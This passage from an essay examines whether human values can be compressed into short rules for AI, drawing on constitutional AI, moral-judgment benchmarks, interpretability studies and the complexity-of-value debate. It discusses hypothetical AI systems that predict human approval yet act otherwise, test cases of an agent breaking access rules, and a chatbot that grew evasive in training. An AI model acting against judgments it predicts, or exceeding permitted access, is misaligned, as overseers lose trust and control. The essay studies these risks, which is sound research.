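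Kundu and colleagues also applied the general principles to a broader set of 97,706 questions. The resulting preference model recognized ordinary harmful answers better than one trained on human judgments of harm. People rated a chatbot trained with this model and with human comparisons of helpfulness as nearly as harmless as one trained on a more detailed constitution. Without the helpfulness comparisons, the chatbot became evasive as training continued.

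This is an impressive result for one idea, but the training involved more than the phrase "a single principle" suggests. The list contained nine versions of the idea, some of which mentioned threats to humanity or an AI system putting its own interests first. The researchers also generated the questions to bring out worrying traits and gave the judging model worked examples. The general principles worked well only when the preference model had 175 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Smaller models trained on the same comparisons did not reliably recognize most of the traits.

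Kundu and colleagues' method leaves the AI system to decide what "good for humanity" means, which they call a potentially huge problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also concludes that the system will fill in the meaning from its training data, and adds that developers may find it hard to detect the resulting bias before release. The length of an instruction therefore depends on how much the system has already learned. Whether short instructions prove that values are simple is a separate question.

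More specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms, so Kundu and colleagues saw a use for both kinds. Developers can also shorten a long list without cutting it to a single principle. *C3AI* (2025) statistically analyzed 58 of Anthropic's principles, selected 15 and trained a model on them. Four of the 15 concern cultural sensitivity, so some principles in the shorter list still appear to overlap. Anthropic published another constitution for its Claude models in 2026.

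### Handing a model one moral theory

A moral theory is another kind of short instruction. *MOREBENCH* (2025) uses 150 dilemmas to test how well language models reason when told to apply one of five theories. For each dilemma, experts in moral philosophy wrote a checklist of at least twenty points that good reasoning under that theory should include or avoid. Another language model then compared the reasoning with the checklist.

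The models averaged 65.9% on Kant's ethics, 64.8% on Bentham's utilitarianism, 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics, and 56.7% on David Gauthier's bargain-based contractarianism. Scores often varied more between models than between theories. On Gauthier's theory, for example, they ranged from 27.3% to 72.2%. All the models date from 2025 and now have successors.

These scores reflect how much of a long checklist the models' reasoning covered, so they don't mean that the models got a third or more of the dilemmas wrong. In a separate check on thirty cases from the main benchmark, where no theory was prescribed, experts wrote arguments of about 500 words that they considered high-quality, yet these scored only 53% to 55%. An essay that short can't cover every point, and models that produce longer reasoning have more chances to do so. The researchers also had only a summary of some commercial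 models' reasoning, which may have lowered those models' scores.

The checklists are useful evidence about compression. The utilitarian principle fits in one sentence, but the experts needed twenty or more points to describe how to apply it well to a single dilemma. Applying it requires working out who is affected, how badly and for how long, and those facts come from the case rather than the principle.

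### Moral directions inside language models

Researchers can also look for moral categories in a language model's internal activity. A model represents a sentence as a list of thousands of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looks for the direction in this space that best separates moral sentences from similar neutral ones. It does this separately for six categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

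The six directions have a shared component, but each is mostly distinct. The average cosine of the angle between them was 0.26, which corresponds to about 75 degrees, compared with a cosine of 0.013 for a matched set of categories unrelated to morality. The cosine would be 1 if the model had only a general detector for moral content and 0 if the categories were unrelated. By a rough calculation, the shared component accounts for about 38% of the directions' squared length, compared with 17% for six unrelated directions.

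Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the directions span five effective dimensions. Five is the most the method could have found, because it starts with six directions and subtracts their average. With twenty categories, it might have found as many as nineteen. The result rules out a single "moral or not" dimension in these models, but it sets no upper limit on the number of moral dimensions.

The study has other limitations. It used small models, with at most about seven billion parameters, and estimated each direction from only 32 pairs of sentences. The shared component might also reflect emotional intensity instead of morality.

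The same study examined 300 dilemmas that set two categories against each other. In one, a nurse breaks the rules by giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. For each kind of dilemma, the study compared the direction that separates it from neutral text with the directions for individual categories. The two categories in conflict accounted for 2.7 times as much of the dilemma's direction as mismatched categories did, but they left most of it unexplained. The model seems to represent a conflict as more than the sum of its two sides, although some of the unexplained part could come from the dilemmas' wording.

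*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* finds separate but related directions for moral categories in 14 larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It also tests whether these directions affect what a model does. Pushing a model's internal activity along one of them predictably shifted the model's answers about that category. A model could contain a direction without using it, so this result is better evidence than the geometry alone that the categories matter to the model's judgments.

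Both studies are about recognizing moral features. The number of directions a model has for these features doesn't determine how complicated the formula for combining them is. The researchers also chose the categories in advance, so neither study shows that these are the categories a model, or a person, would need.

### Teaching AI systems to imagine agreements

Levine and colleagues propose a different kind of short instruction, about how to decide instead of what to value. They theorize that people approximate what everyone affected would agree to, using rules or imagined bargains depending on the stakes, and they want AI systems to do the same. For example, an AI system that knows every neighbor has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party could recognize that the 10 p.m. noise rule serves no purpose that night.

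They offer one way to write the goal as a formula. The system should choose the method $m$ that maximizes

$$E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement the method produces, $\Delta u_i$ is how much person $i$ gains from it compared with no cooperation, and $C$ measures the resources the method uses, including computation and the effort of asking people what they want. The product of the gains comes from the Nash bargaining solution.

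The formula is short because all the information about people's interests is in the estimates of their gains. Its result also depends on the choice of units. If two people are involved and we measure everything in units half as large, the product becomes four times as big while the term for effort only doubles. Extra effort then looks more worthwhile, although nothing about the situation has changed. Developers would have to fix a scale before a system could use the formula to decide when to stop thinking.

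Levine and colleagues used written prompts instead of calculating the formula. They wrote 240 cases in which an AI agent could break a rule, for instance by opening a protected file that belongs to a research partner it can't reach. In the 120 easy cases, only the rule-breaker would benefit, so following the rule and imagining a bargain give the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, everyone would benefit from breaking the rule.

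With a minimal prompt, the models were reasonably accurate, though noticeably less so on the hard cases. When prompted to apply rules, they wrote little and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. When prompted to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most. Another prompt told them to choose between these two methods based on the stakes and how unusual the case was. With this prompt, they were highly accurate on the easy cases while writing less, and they switched to negotiation more often on the hard ones. It helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

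So a few sentences can change how a model reasons and save some of the effort. The accuracy scores are less informative, because Levine and colleagues labeled the cases themselves and defined the correct answer as the one a bargain would produce. The negotiation prompt therefore gives the model the method that determines the correct answer. The labels may also differ from ordinary people's judgments. For example, most participants in the experiment about Hank and his neighbor's property rejected every request they saw. If people judged the hard cases the same way, a system that predicted their answers perfectly would get a low score on this test.

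## Arguments about the complexity of value, set against the data

A language model can follow a constitution of a few sentences only because it has already learned a lot about what phrases such as "good for humanity" mean. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued since 2007 that nobody could write that meaning down briefly. His claim may conflict with the finding that twenty-two numbers predict most choices about self-driving cars, depending on what counts as part of the description.

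### The thesis

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky imagines programmers who must write out an AI system's goals in full, without letting the system learn more from people. He claims that goals that produce acceptable results would have to contain a lot of information. He measures this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. He disputes the idea that we want freedom only because it makes us happy. A powerful system that cared only about happiness, he argues, would have no use for freedom, because it would have better ways to produce happiness, such as creating huge numbers of brains set to maximum happiness.

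He expects every attempt to reduce the list to one principle to fail, partly because short descriptions are rare. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed even to 990 bytes. But this is a fact about random strings, and people's moral judgments are not random, so we need data to find out how far they compress.

Yudkowsky also holds that value is fragile. On this view, a system with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life might achieve none of the value rather than 95%, for instance if the missing part required someone to be conscious. His *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives the example of a mind that has nearly all human values except a dislike of repetition, so it replays one ideal experience forever.

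Yudkowsky argues that values, unlike the search for truth, have no simple core. The core of the search for truth is to prefer simple hypotheses that match the evidence, and it let a species that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes discover general relativity. One testable implication is that if values have no such core, a system that judges well on familiar problems may fail on unfamiliar ones. Evidence from the Swiss experiments with real money is mixed. Weights fitted to students' choices about dividing money also predicted much of their behavior in trust games, but wrongly implied that altruists would never punish anyone.

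### Three parts of a description

The full length of a description of people's moral judgments has three parts:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{rule}} + L_{\text{features}} + L_{\text{exceptions}}$$

The first is the combination rule, the second is the definitions of its features, and the third is the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly.

For the Moral Machine data, the first and third parts are easy to estimate. Without a model, recording 15.2 million two-way choices takes 15.2 million bits. With the hybrid model, it takes about 0.76 bits per choice, converting from the model's AIC, or 11.6 million in all. The model's twenty-two weights take about 700 bits even at 32 bits each, so they save more than 5,000 times their own length. The neural network would need about 11.0 million bits for the choices, only about 0.6 million fewer than the hybrid. The final model closes nearly all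 of that gap with some 200 weights, which take less than 7,000 bits. Most of the remaining 11 million bits probably reflect people disagreeing with one another or answering inconsistently.

This looks like strong evidence against complexity, but it leaves out the definitions. Suppose a town council wants to send a formula with twenty-two weights, for features such as "harm" and "criminal", to two recipients. One is a clerk who speaks English. The other is a program whose only input is the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and which needs a million bits to define each feature. All the numbers are invented:

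| Part of the message | Clerk | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty-two weights | 700 bits | 700 bits |
| Names or definitions of the features | 1,000 bits | 22,000,000 bits |
| Exceptions | 5,000 bits | 5,000 bits |
| Total | 6,700 bits | 22,005,700 bits |

The weights make up a tenth of the clerk's message and about 0.003% of the program's. The clerk needs only the word "criminal" because he already knows about courts, laws and convictions, and he can handle awkward cases, such as a woman who broke the law by hiding refugees from a murderous government. "Harm" is no easier to define, since a surgeon's cut and a mugger's cut may look the same in a photograph.

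There is no neutral recipient against which to measure the complexity of values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an object's complexity depends on the programming language used to describe it, and can differ by an arbitrarily large amount between two languages. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for a full account of a person's values. A claim that values are simple or complex is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the recipient already knows.

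The experiments mostly measured how long a moral rule must be when the features it uses are already defined. They show that the rule is short and has few patterned exceptions, at least for the cases that researchers chose. Yudkowsky's thesis concerns something closer to the length of instructions for a program, which would also have to define those features, so a good fit over ready-made features is no evidence against it.

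### Asking a language model

Language models change the argument because they come with much of the clerk's knowledge. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that researchers at MIRI expected two separate difficulties, writing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would and making an AI system pursue what the function rates highly. Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to overcoming the first, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. He does not claim that GPT-4 would pursue the outcomes it rated as good.

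Results from later models support his prediction that such answers would improve. The best models agree with the majority of human annotators on almost nine in ten everyday cases, although they still give different reasons.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of values matters because developers have to get them into a system's preferences, which is harder when the values are complicated. Another participant summed up Barnett's position as the very short program "and now call GPT and ask it what's good", which Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. A critic objected that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. Defenders of Barnett answered that a stranger would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model can be part of the system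 that makes the decision.

Both programs are short because the long part of the description is stored elsewhere, in a stranger's brain or in a model's parameters. This does shorten the total description if the system needs that knowledge anyway. One commenter therefore proposed measuring a goal's complexity given everything the system has already learned about the world. By that measure, human values could be fairly simple for a language model but enormously complex for a program that starts with no knowledge.

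The success of language models doesn't refute the complexity of value thesis. In defining it, Yudkowsky denies that there is a "simple and non-meta solution", and asking people, or a model trained on their writing, is a "meta" solution. Their success does make the thesis less of an obstacle in practice. Barnett concludes that the thesis implies developers should have systems learn values, which they already do, instead of coding values by hand.

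Predicting a judgment is still different from acting on it. A con artist may predict what a victim would call wrong and do it anyway. The language models asked about reporting friends' crimes likewise predicted behavior that they did not endorse. Some commenters questioned how anyone could know that GPT-4 was "only predicting" human preferences, since training had also changed how it behaved. Others granted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but doubted that more powerful systems would. Moral judgment tests can't settle the dispute because they score only a model's answers, and a system that ignored those answers when it acted would get the same score.

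### Why a good average can mislead

Accuracy is an average over the cases in a test. A planning system instead uses its formula to compare many options, then carries out the one with the highest score. If the formula greatly overrates a few terrible options, the system is most likely to choose one of those.

Suppose a formula rates plans correctly except for one in every 10,000, which is a disaster that it rates above all the good plans. The formula is 99.99% accurate, but the risk grows with the number of plans the system compares:

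| Plans compared | Chance that the top-rated plan is a disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an imaginary device that makes whatever outcome its user specifies more likely. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he asks for her to be as far as possible from its center. In ordinary rescues, distance would be a good measure of success. The device makes the gas main explode, which throws her body high into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. People don't think to forbid such plans because they would never consider them. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky stressed that the story is about how complex people's wants are and does not imply that an AI system would fail to understand those wants.

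The models in the moral judgment experiments have similar weaknesses. A simple sum using the weights invented earlier for the car case, 1.3 for an infant and 0.1 for a dog, would let the infant die to save fourteen dogs. The Moral Machine never put more than five characters in a group, so a formula could fit its data very well and still make this mistake. Even with groups that small, a car that followed the fitted hybrid model would save the cat instead of the pregnant woman crossing illegally.

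Using a language model as the scoring function doesn't remove the problem. GPT-4o-mini closely matched people's ratings of familiar acts, but it rated a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners near the top of the scale. A system searching for highly rated acts would quickly find such a campaign.

How much this matters depends on how hard the system searches. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines fragility as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions under *extreme* optimization. A chatbot that compares a few draft answers is near the top of the table above, where average accuracy is a fair guide to the risk. No experiment on people's moral judgments has tested a formula by using it to search 100,000 options.

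The kind of error matters too. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fairly robust once they are fully specified, and that the fragility is in the initial definitions. The burning building example fits this view. Someone who cares about his mother 10% too little will still rescue her in nearly every case, but leaving "alive" out of the definition of a rescue can ruin the result. If so, the greatest danger is in the part of the description that the experimenters supplied. A comment on the same essay adds that a system may produce things it isn't aiming for, as the modern economy produces carbon dioxide. Freedom might survive as a byproduct of a system that aimed only for happiness, though Yudkowsky's example of the contented brains suggests that it would not survive if the system searched thoroughly for ways to produce happiness.

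Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* presents the related view that only a narrow range of long-run futures would achieve most of the value possible, and that many others would fall far short even if they seemed fantastically advanced. The experiments provide little evidence about this view because participants judged single acts and policies, not whole futures.

### Error to discard or value to keep

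Some of a formula's exceptions may be mistakes that people would be glad to lose. Others may be part of what they care about. The economist Robin Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, offers a way to think about the difference by comparing the search for moral principles to drawing a curve through scattered points. Intuitions about particular cases are the points, and a set of principles is the curve. A person also needs a view of how often intuitions go wrong and of how plausible each theory was beforehand. The best theory is the one with the highest value of

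$$P(\text{intuitions} \mid \text{theory}) \times P(\text{theory})$$

This closely resembles description length. Taking logarithms turns the product into a charge for the theory plus a charge for the exceptions.

Which theory a person's moral intuitions support can depend on how much the person trusts them. Suppose a simple theory matches eight of the person's ten intuitions and a complicated theory matches all ten, but the simple one seemed 100 times as probable at the start. If intuitions are wrong 5% of the time, each mismatch lowers the simple theory's odds by a factor of 19 (0.95/0.05). Two mismatches lower them by a factor of 361, so the complicated theory ends up 3.6 times as probable as the simple one. If intuitions are wrong 30% of the time, two mismatches lower the odds by a factor of only 5.4, and the simple theory stays about 18 times as probable.

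Hanson trusts them little, because they vary with the wording of a question, between individuals and between cultures. Hanson, in *Minimal Morality*, asks which principle would survive if we expected very large errors. His answer begins with trivial cases, such as picking up a dropped pencil, where it is fine for people to do what they want if nobody else minds. He generalizes this to the principle that it is good for people to get what they want, which is close to preference utilitarianism. (One reader objected that picking up a pencil is hardly a moral case at all.)

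The philosopher Nick Beckstead gives three reasons for distrusting intuitions in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*: past societies accepted morally absurd practices, psychologists have found that irrelevant factors sway people's judgments, and some of our firmest convictions contradict one another. His *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future* (2013) recommends judging a theory by how it does on whole classes of cases instead of rejecting it over a few counterexamples. Powers warns in *Moral Overfitting* that moral philosophers risk overfitting, the error of tailoring a model to the noise in its data.

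But noise favors simple theories mainly when there are few data. With 100 intuitions and 20 mismatches, the complicated theory in the example would be favored by more than 200,000 to one, even with an error rate of 30%. This assumes that the errors are independent. If self-interest biases a hundred judgments in the same direction, the extra cases add little evidence. Hanson thinks hidden bias towards oneself and one's group is common.

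The repeated tests of trolley and kidney dilemmas give some idea of the random error in people's judgments, but they can't detect a bias that is the same every week. They also don't show whether disagreement between people is error in Hanson's sense, which depends on whether there is one right answer about who should get the kidney.

Some of the exceptions in the Moral Machine data look like mistakes and others do not, and we can't tell which are which from their size. If people settled doubts about the right of way in favor of whomever they already preferred, that is the kind of bias Hanson describes. But visitors also excused a child crossing illegally alone. Many people would defend that judgment on reflection, and a theory that left it out would lose a real distinction.

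### The pluralist reply

Pluralists reject the preference for one simple principle. The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, including duties to keep promises, repair wrongs, show gratitude and avoid harming others. He thought that none reduces to another and that there is no formula for deciding which matters most when they conflict. He also thought it more important for a moral theory to fit the facts than to be simple.

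The economist Bryan Caplan took a related position in a debate with Hanson. Caplan (2009) starts from a case he is sure of, that it would be wrong to walk over and punch Hanson. He generalizes to the other people in the room, then notes exceptions, such as a boxing match to which Hanson has agreed. On this approach, an exception is something a person has learned about morality, so treating it as noise discards evidence. Pluralists can also ask why the true theory should be simple, since moral philosophers have no agreed record of success with simple laws like the one physicists have.

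The data support the claim that moral judgment depends on several kinds of features more than the claim that the way those features combine varies from case to case. Models that included both outcomes and rules predicted choices better than models with only one, and adding universalization improved predictions about line-cutting. But models with fixed weights did nearly as well as models with flexible ones on both the car dilemmas and the kidney choices. We would expect a larger gap if the weight of each duty varied greatly from case to case. However, those cases involved few of Ross's duties, and none involved a promise or a debt of gratitude.

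### The same choices from opposite values

Suppose we want a machine to learn a person's values from behavior and allow for mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough. They divide an explanation of behavior into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes any biases. An explanation fits if

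$$p(R) = \pi$$

where $\pi$ is everything the person would do in every situation.

Many absurd explanations fit a person's behavior perfectly. The person might want nothing and act this way regardless, want only to perform exactly these actions and plan flawlessly, or want the opposite of what we suppose and always pick the worst means of getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, such explanations are among the simplest that fit. They also prove that any sensible explanation $(p, R)$, where $p$ is the person's planning method and $R$ is their reward function, has a reversed version $(-p, -R)$ that fits equally well and is about as simple.

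In the softmax rule, the reversal changes the sign of the steepness β and of every value. The predictions stay the same because they depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value. The same fit to the Moral Machine data could therefore describe visitors who value infants and usually choose the option they prefer, or visitors who hate infants and usually choose the option they like less. Researchers get the first description by assuming that β is positive, which no amount of choice data could confirm.

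Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method of separating wants from mistakes. But a person's brain could still contain something like wants and a planner. In that case the sensible explanation might also be the shortest, though the reversed explanation would be about equally short.

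The mistake could be serious. If we assume nothing about how a person turns goals into actions, then whatever a machine does to serve that person, some reward function that fits the person's behavior would make the loss at least half as bad as the worst possible.

People constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Most of the experiments asked people what is right, and this relies on one such assumption, that the answers are sincere reports of what people value. That assumption isn't enough to tell which answers are mistakes. A description of a person's values would also have to include the rest of the normative assumptions, which nobody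 has yet written out.
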